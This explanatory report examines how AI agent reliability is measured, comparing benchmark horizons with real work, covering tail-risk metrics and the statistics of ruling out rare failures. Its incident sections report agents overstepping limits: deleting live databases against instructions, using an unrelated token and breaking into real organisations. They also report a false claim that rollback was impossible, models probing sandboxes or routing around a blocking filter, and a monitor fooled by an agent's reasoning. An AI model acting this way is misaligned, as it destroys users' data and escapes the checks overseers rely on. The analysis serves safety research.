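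The gap also looks larger as a ratio between horizons than as a difference in success rates. On benchmarks, the strongest recent models have reached a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours, a working week. If an agent with that horizon had a success curve with the slope fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 in the section on task length, it should succeed at about 82% of the tasks in OpenAI's shorter band and 75% of those in the longer one. The actual unaided rates were 46% and 35%. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a gap of 36 to 40 percentage points corresponds to a very large difference in horizon length. The gap is still serious, since a manager who relied on the benchmark would expect about four in five of the shorter tasks to be finished and would get fewer than half.

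### Three objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections: ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index explains little of the gap. The earlier estimate, which doesn't use ECI, gives an 80% horizon of 3 to 10 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week. That is still 15 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Errors in human task times can't explain the gap either. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the benchmark times and OpenAI's estimates were both off by that much in opposite directions, the combined factor would be only about 5. The objection does weaken the larger ratios of 133 and 177, because they rest on a horizon of 26.7 hours,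 well beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably in May.

Anthropic's agents may well do better on real work than OpenAI's or Google's, but Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. It instead reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds. Better performance by Anthropic's agents also can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with benchmark estimates for matching models.

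Impossible tasks are a much better objection. A researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a job that is failing because of a broken machine. Benchmark designers try to find and remove such tasks, but nobody removes them from a working day. Even a small share has a large effect on the 80% horizon. The table shows what would happen to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour:

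| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 15% | 6 hours | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it could do that only on very short tasks. A fixed share of impossible tasks would also help explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew while its 50% horizon more than doubled. Any other cause of failure that doesn't depend on task length, such as an agent misreading a request, would have the same effect.

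But this can't account for the whole gap. An expected success rate of 82% would fall to 46% only if about 44% of the tasks were impossible. That seems far too many, especially since researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

Human intervention probably explains another part of the gap. On a benchmark, an agent works alone to the end, so a run that starts badly can still pass if the agent recovers. In real work, a researcher who sees the bad start may step in, and the task then doesn't count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have recovered. If half of October's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still involved an intervention, the total success rate in that band would have been 70%, close to the 75% that the benchmark curve predicts. The share involving an intervention was probably below half by then, because the agents had improved. But some of the gap may still reflect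 how much steering agents get and how much they need, rather than what they can do.

Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended at these companies. The evidence that underlying ability differs by a factor of 33 is much weaker.

### Work that needs judgement

Most benchmarks also leave out work that no program can grade. METR saw early that this might matter, and in its original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues rated how "messy" their tasks were. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. None of the tasks was as messy as original research.

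According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update includes a task in which AI models design new evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On designing evaluations, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can reach the bar even if METR's staff would not use it.

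METR's reviews of individual models show the same divide. Shortly before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was a contest to train a small language model efficiently, where the result is a measurement that needs no interpretation. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

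Progress on judgement is hard to track because the graders disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their preference. Even on these, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference only 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model is clearly worse than the researchers but may be only slightly better than chance.

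Experts who have already discussed the question agree on only 77% of pairs of research proposals, so no agent could show a 99% success rate at choosing between them. A time horizon at a success rate of 80% or above would not make sense here either. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Automatic grading can mislead even on ordinary software work, because tests cover only part of what a user wants. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the work as a project maintainer would and found that none of it was ready to merge as it stood. Code that worked still had incomplete tests and documentation or was badly written. The model is now old, so the size of the gap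 between the two results is weak evidence about current agents, but the cause remains, since tests check what the code does and miss most of what a colleague would object to.

An agent can finish a task and still do something the user didn't expect. For example, it might fix the bug it was asked to fix but also rewrite three files that nobody had mentioned.

Some benchmarks can detect this because the grader has a complete record of the correct result. This is how τ-Banking caught the unrequested fraud disputes. Real users know only part of what the result should be, leave much of that unstated, and may discover the rest only when something is wrong.

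An agent can also leave out something the user didn't know to ask for. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data to AI developers, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether it would be better to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. The rule normally requires the owner to have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, and the agent didn't mention that Anna will therefore stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A grader that checked only the answer to her question would have passed the agent, but Anna could lose the exclusion if the sale fell through and she took a year to find another buyer.

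Real work that is first judged a success can also later be found wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Anyone scoring the work on the day of release would have counted at least three flawed manuscripts as successes.

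## Why an average success rate hides rare, severe failures

A success rate counts every failed run equally, whether or not the harm can be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its flawed mathematical manuscripts the day after it released them, but an agent that deletes a company's customer records or emails them to a stranger may do permanent harm.

To tell such failures apart, a tester has to record how often each kind happens and how much harm it does, which is its severity. A tail failure is a rare failure that is far more harmful than an ordinary one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contrasts a harmless time-out with a catastrophic data leak. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) judges severity by how widely the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. All four depend largely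 on where the agent works and what it is allowed to do, so the same mistake can be trivial in one company and ruinous in another.

### Expected loss and expected shortfall

Expected loss combines frequency and severity in one number. If each kind of failure has a probability *p* per run and a cost *c*, then:

expected loss = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of runs, or in some other fraction that the tester chooses.

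Suppose Agent X fails in 10% of its runs, and each failure costs $10. Agent Y has $10 failures in only 2% of its runs, but in another 0.01%, or one run in 10,000, it causes $100,000 of damage.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Expected loss per run | $1 | $10.20 |
| Loss that 99% of runs stay within | $10 | $10 |
| Expected shortfall (worst 1% of runs) | $10 | about $1,010 |

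Y succeeds more often than X, but its failures cost ten times as much per run on average. Severe failures add $10 to Y's expected loss per run (0.0001 × $100,000), while ordinary failures add only 20 cents. The worst 1% of Y's runs cost about $1,010 on average, because they include the 0.01% that cost $100,000 and another 0.99% that cost $10.

A test of 1,000 runs would usually favour the wrong agent. Nine in ten such tests would include none of Y's severe failures. In those tests, Y would have about 20 cheap failures and an average loss of 20 cents per run, compared with about 100 failures and $1 for X. In the remaining tests, at least one severe failure would push Y's average loss to $100 or more. No test of this size can therefore give a result near Y's true average loss of $10.20.

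The third row of the table is what banks call value-at-risk, and it is the same for both agents because it does not measure how bad the worst 1% gets. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, says expected shortfall makes up for this weakness. In 2016 the committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules.

Expected shortfall has limitations too. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that when failures are rarer than the chosen fraction, expected shortfall is proportional to the ordinary average. If Y stopped making its $10 mistakes, for example, its expected loss would be $10 and its expected shortfall would be 100 times that, $1,000, which adds no information. Expected shortfall also averages the losses within the tail. An agent that caused $10 million of damage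 once in a million runs would therefore score the same as Y, even though a small company might survive losing $100,000 but not $10 million.

Both measures require a value for the harm each failure causes, but most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail. Real incidents give a better idea of what that harm depends on.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He described what the app should do, and the agent wrote the code.

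According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Some database queries then came back empty, and the agent responded with commands that deleted data. Lemkin had assumed the app had a separate database for testing, but it had only one database, so the commands deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

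The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. It had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

A success rate would have counted the data loss as one failed request among the many Lemkin made in nine days, the same as a misplaced button. The harm was so large because the agent had permission to change the live database. If the test and live databases had been separate, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit announced automatic separation within 72 hours and now connects agent sessions to a development database. The rollback feature made the loss temporary, but it could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent.

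### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. The day after the company lost its database, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how it happened, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On April 24 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of PocketOS's system. It found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed data to be deleted.

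The agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging and didn't check, but the volume held the live database. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, which also deleted the volume's backups. Crane told Aquino that the whole thing took nine seconds (*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, 2026).

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had any record of these customers. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway said the data was later recovered.

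This run would have counted toward a success rate as one failure on a routine task. It might even have counted as a success if the grader had checked only whether staging worked again.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and could not be limited. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the broadest one was the easiest to create. Railway's dashboard also gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway (2026) has since added the same 48-hour window to that interface. With either a narrower token or that window, the agent's mistake would have done PocketOS very little harm.

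### Anthropic's security tests, 2026

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a model had entered real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. By September Anthropic had identified a seventh, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

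The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation and stopped when it concluded the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, from which 15 real systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database. When Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

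The Mythos 5 run timed out, so it would have counted in a success rate as an ordinary failure to find the flag. If the agent had found the flag with the same package, the run would have counted as a success.

Without the open connection, the same actions would have hurt nobody. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests. The harm could still have been worse. The repository removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

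### How scale makes rare failures regular

A customer who uses Agent Y ten times a day would wait an average of 1,000 days, or almost three years, for a severe failure. If all its customers together run it 10,000 times a day, its provider would see about one severe failure a day, causing $100,000 of damage. Most customers could still truthfully report that they had never had a severe failure.

Most tests cover only a tiny fraction of the number of queries a model handles once deployed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

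A larger deployment also brings more unusual requests, some much more likely than average to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each query in a test, the probability that it would produce a harmful answer. They found that the highest probability in a batch rises predictably as the batch grows. They could therefore use the riskiest queries in a set of 900 to forecast the highest probability in a set of 90,000. When the harmful answer was information about dangerous chemicals or organisms, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

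Such forecasts work only if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, but the failures in this section came from conditions that nobody had tested. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, so it had no results to extrapolate from. The PocketOS deletion required a mismatched credential, an accessible token with excessive permissions and an interface with no undo, all in the same run. Bourigault and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty in measuring rare failures. Agents seldom reach the steps where the worst outcomes begin, so testing with complete runs uses almost all of the budget on other steps.

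### Why copies of one model fail together

The estimate of one severe failure a day assumes that Agent Y's runs fail independently. But every copy of a model has the same training, and many copies work with the same instructions and tools. A misleading error message after a software update, for example, could make thousands of them fail in the same way on the same day.

Suppose that on one day in 10,000 such a trigger makes every run fail severely, and that Y never fails severely on any other day. At 10,000 runs a day, the two patterns compare as follows, leaving out the $10 failures:

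| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per run | $10 | $10 |
| Severe failures on a typical day | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Severe failures on a very bad day | 6 or more, about once in 5 years | 10,000, about once in 27 years |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of days | about $440,000 | $10 million |

The expected loss per run and the expected shortfall per run are the same whether or not failures coincide. A provider could budget for failures that occur separately, but if they coincide, it might lose a billion dollars in a day after decades without a severe failure.

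Anthropic's incidents are closer to the second pattern. All four Opus 4.7 runs faced the same misconfigured exercise and attacked the same company. When Anthropic simulated an exercise with similar flaws, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate in real use is probably lower, because the simulation software was set up to provoke bad behaviour, but 82% is still far higher than six runs in 141,006. Severe failures may be very rare across all of a model's work but happen most of the time on one task, just as Agent A in the first section always failed the same 20 tasks.

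One training decision can also affect every copy of a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a real obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving out this training a mistake that probably made the model worse behaved than its successors.

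Having a second copy of an agent check the first is a common precaution, but it is less effective when both copies tend to make the same mistakes. If a checker missed one severe failure in 100, and its misses were independent of the agent's mistakes, it would reduce Y's severe failures from one in 10,000 runs to one in a million. If the checker shared the agent's misunderstanding half the time, the rate would be at least one in 20,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warns against multiplying their failure rates.

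Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of a model fail together partly because they share a context. During its run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. Similarly, a monitor based on another Claude model flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning. A checker is therefore more independent if it sees the agent's actions but not its explanation, even if it is a copy of the same model.

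### Limiting the damage instead of measuring the agent

Many engineers conclude that the way to prevent severe failures is to limit what an agent can damage, keep backups out of its reach and make its actions reversible, not to measure the agent. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Writing for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar similarly argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* (2026) that containment and long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

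If an undo feature reduced the cost of each of Agent Y's severe failures from $100,000 to $500, Y's expected loss would fall from $10.20 to 25 cents per run, well below Agent X's $1, although Y would be no more reliable. A developer could build this feature without knowing how often Y fails severely. To get the same result by improving the agent, the developer would have to reduce its severe failures from one in 10,000 runs to one in two million, and no affordable test could confirm that rate.

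The incidents also show that instructions give little protection. Replit's agent ignored eleven warnings, and PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive actions. Anthropic measured the effect by inserting into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Crane, who was otherwise very critical of Railway, agrees that limits have to be built into the systems an agent uses rather than into its instructions.

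Even on this view, the agent will sometimes do something terrible if it can. Abdelwahab writes that an agent often fails to distinguish live systems from test systems, and may make things worse while trying to correct a mistake. Limiting its permissions works well for a coding agent that needs only test data. It helps less when an agent's job requires dangerous permissions, as when it maintains live databases or pays suppliers.

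Some actions also can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted database, but it can't take back customer records that a stranger has copied. Even a reversible action can be undone only if someone notices it in time. Railway's window for reversing one is 48 hours, while Anthropic didn't find one of its incidents, which happened in January, until August.

The limits on an agent can also fail, and their failures are as rare and hard to test for as the agent's. Railway already had narrower tokens and a delay on deletions, but the agent used an older route that bypassed both. Crane says Railway's chief executive replied that this shouldn't have been possible and that the company had tests for it. Anthropic and its testing partner believed the exercises had no internet connection.

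If gaps in the limits and mistakes by the agent were independent, severe harm would still be extremely rare, because a mistake would have to coincide with a gap. But an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task will find gaps more often than it would by chance. PocketOS's agent searched for a token when it lacked permission. When Anthropic simulated Mythos 5's response to a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions to get around it, although the filter usually stopped those too.

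For this reason, Anthropic does not consider containment enough. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented them, but also found that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It now treats secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers and wants its models to behave well when other layers fail.

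Testers can measure part of that behaviour before it causes a severe failure. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. A few dozen runs are enough to reveal differences that large, but a tester would need tens of thousands of runs to see more than one or two of Agent Y's severe failures.

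## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

An agent that fails severely once in 2,000 runs has a 61% chance of getting through a 1,000-run test without a severe failure. A test with no severe failures therefore puts an upper limit on how often they happen but can't show that they never do, and it is easy to claim a lower limit than the test supports.

### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability *q* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, testers usually ask which failure rate would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

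(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so:

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: with no failures in *n* independent runs, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which applies limits of this kind to agents, traces the statistics back to 1934. Solving the equation exactly gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), and a similar calculation covers a test with one failure:

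| To show a failure rate below | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,000 |

Confirming a 99% success rate on ten-minute tasks would take 299 runs without a failure. Reading a 99% time horizon off a curve can't confirm that rate. Confirming 99.999%, the strictest threshold that Rabanser and colleagues proposed for unattended work, would take almost 300,000 runs without a failure.

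The 95% is the chance that the test rejects an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, not the chance that an agent that passes is below the limit. If a company tested 20 agents whose failure rates were exactly at the limit, it would expect one of them to pass. The test also rejects many good agents. An agent whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

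### Why repeated runs at the same task count for less

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs at the same task tend to end the same way. When every task gets *m* runs, testers can correct for this with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the within-task correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. For the three imaginary agents in the first section, *r* is 1 for Agent A, 0 for Agent B and 0.375 for Agent C.

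Suppose a tester runs each of 100 tasks 30 times and sees no failures. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194, independent runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

For example, an agent might fail half the time on a few tasks and never on the rest, which gives a correlation of about 0.5. Thirty runs of each task would almost certainly expose any bad one, so if no run fails, the 100 tasks probably include no bad ones. But by the rule of three, up to 3% of all the tasks the agent might face could still be bad. Since the agent fails half its runs on those, its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. Repeating the same 100 tasks can't lower that limit, because the effective number of runs never exceeds 100/0.5, or 200. One run of each of 3,000 different tasks, with no failures, would lower it to 0.1%.

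A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. On GAIA, it was 0.46 for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 to 0.77 for the four agents with success rates above 65%.

But those correlations come from ordinary failures, and a test with no severe failures can't be used to estimate how correlated severe ones are. Anthropic's incidents suggest that the correlation could be high, since four of the break-ins came from runs of the same misconfigured exercise. A cautious tester would so count tasks instead of runs, which gives a limit of 3% in this example.

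Related questions also make ordinary scores less precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Accounting for this tripled the margin of error, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Similarly, 3,000 agent tasks generated from 50 templates may be only as informative as a much smaller number of unrelated tasks.

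Miller also calculated how quickly the benefit of repeating questions shrinks. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. *evalci* (2026) notes that these corrections are decades old and packages them as a free software library, because testers had lacked a standard tool that accepts evaluation results.

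### How grading errors limit what a test can show

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Write *a* for the share of good runs that the grader wrongly fails, and *b* for the share of bad runs that it wrongly passes. Then:

measured failure rate = *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

For a perfect agent, *q* is 0 and the measured failure rate is *a*. The test cannot measure a failure rate lower than *a*, however many runs it includes.

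In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that did everything right but failed those 24 tasks because of the errors would still have had a measured failure rate of 48%.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the same 50 tasks before they knew of the Amazon audit. In nine tasks, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading. When they removed all 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

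Some of that rise was inevitable because the audit started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and its AI judges looked for errors only in failed runs. This is a sensible way to find runs that the grader wrongly failed, but it can't find runs that the grader wrongly passed.

τ-bench has that problem too. Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing at all would pass 38% of the airline tasks. It would pass them every time, so its pass^k would be 38% for any *k*.

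For rare failures, wrongly passed runs are the more serious problem. If a test of 3,000 runs produces 30 apparent failures, a person can read all 30 and discard the false alarms, but nobody will read the other 2,970. If the grader misses a share *b* of real failures, the rule of three becomes:

*q* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *b*))

A grader that misses half of all severe failures doubles the limit. One that can't detect them at all provides no limit. This could happen if the grader checks only the final database and the agent has emailed customer records to a stranger. Testers can measure *b* by planting known failures among the runs, but to show that a grader misses fewer than 1% of them, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

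Removing faulty tasks lowers the floor on the measured failure rate, but auditors don't always agree on which tasks are faulty. The two human audits of τ-bench agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, 20 of which both flagged as faulty. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks that the Amazon audit had cleared, but Kirgis and colleagues found errors in five of those. An agent that always failed those five would have a measured failure rate of at least 19%. GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of its runs on the 26 tasks, so it is hard to know how many of its failures were real.

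Faulty tasks also distort other measures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked better calibrated on the 26 tasks than on all 50, because an agent appears overconfident when it is confident in a correct solution that gets marked wrong.

Even if all 26 tasks were sound, they would be too few to rule out rare failures. If each task always ended the same way, a perfect score on all 26 would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

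### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier because civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

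Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs had been removed. But each bug would take longer to appear than the one before, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strictly a tester has to restart the count of clean runs after every fix. The same applies whenever a developer changes an agent's model, instructions or tools.

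Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion in a different way. They found that an observer with no prior opinion, after watching a system run for some time without failing, should give it a 50% chance of lasting that long again. An agent with 2,995 clean runs would therefore have roughly even odds of failing at least once in the next 2,995. At 10,000 runs a day, a provider's customers would complete those in about seven hours.

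An observer with good reasons to trust the system can be more confident in it, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a tester who can run the system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably last a million hours. The tester essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

A developer's good record provides only modest support for such a belief. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successful products, the ninth therefore has a one-in-ten chance of missing its target. The formula also applies only if the ninth resembles the first eight, which is doubtful for a new AI model.

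Self-driving cars raised the question again. In the United States, people die in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated how far a fleet of 100 test cars would have to drive, day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, to measure its own rate:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
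|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The first row uses the rule of three. The figure in the last row is about 40 times larger because proving a modest improvement requires counting many failures instead of seeing none. By the same formula, it would take about 124,000 independent runs to show that an agent with a failure rate of 0.08% is better than a known benchmark of 0.1%.

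Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testers can measure a fleet's injury rate much sooner than its death rate. But injury data can't confirm the assumption that a car that causes fewer injuries will also cause fewer deaths. Similarly, data on an agent's ordinary mistakes can't confirm that an agent that makes fewer of them will also make fewer severe ones.

AI agents are easier to test than cars in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once. If each run takes an hour, 29,956 runs would take one copy almost three and a half years but 1,000 copies only 30 hours. It is harder to find 29,956 tasks that are different enough to count separately, and to grade the results. A person who spent ten minutes grading each run would need about 5,000 hours.

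At much lower failure rates, cost becomes prohibitive too. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if over a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ruling out that rate would take three billion clean runs. A GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 a run on τ-bench, and at that price the runs would cost over $1 billion.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a test

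A pass or a fail shows little about how close an agent came to failing. Jones and colleagues get more information by estimating *p*, each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a *p* of one in a million, and a larger set of queries will probably contain some with a higher *p*.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, describes how the highest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

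score = −ln(−ln *p*)

If the distribution of scores has a Gumbel tail, one of the standard kinds, the expected highest score among *n* queries rises linearly with ln *n*. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment, and converts the result back to a probability.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top query in 100 typically has a *p* of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 a *p* of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecasts are then:

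| Number of queries | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

All 1,000 test queries would probably have produced harmless answers, and yet the forecast warns of a query that succeeds one time in 15.

The same method gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*) over all queries. This chance can be high even if every *p* is small. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer will produce at least one 63% of the time.

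Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000. When the behaviour was producing a specific sentence of dangerous chemical or biological instructions, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability among the queries were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

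The forecast is reliable only if the test queries resemble the real ones and the ten worst already show the shape of the tail. The second condition is fragile because a different sample of queries may have a different ten worst. It also fails if the worst failures have a separate cause that none of the test queries triggers, as in the PocketOS deletion.

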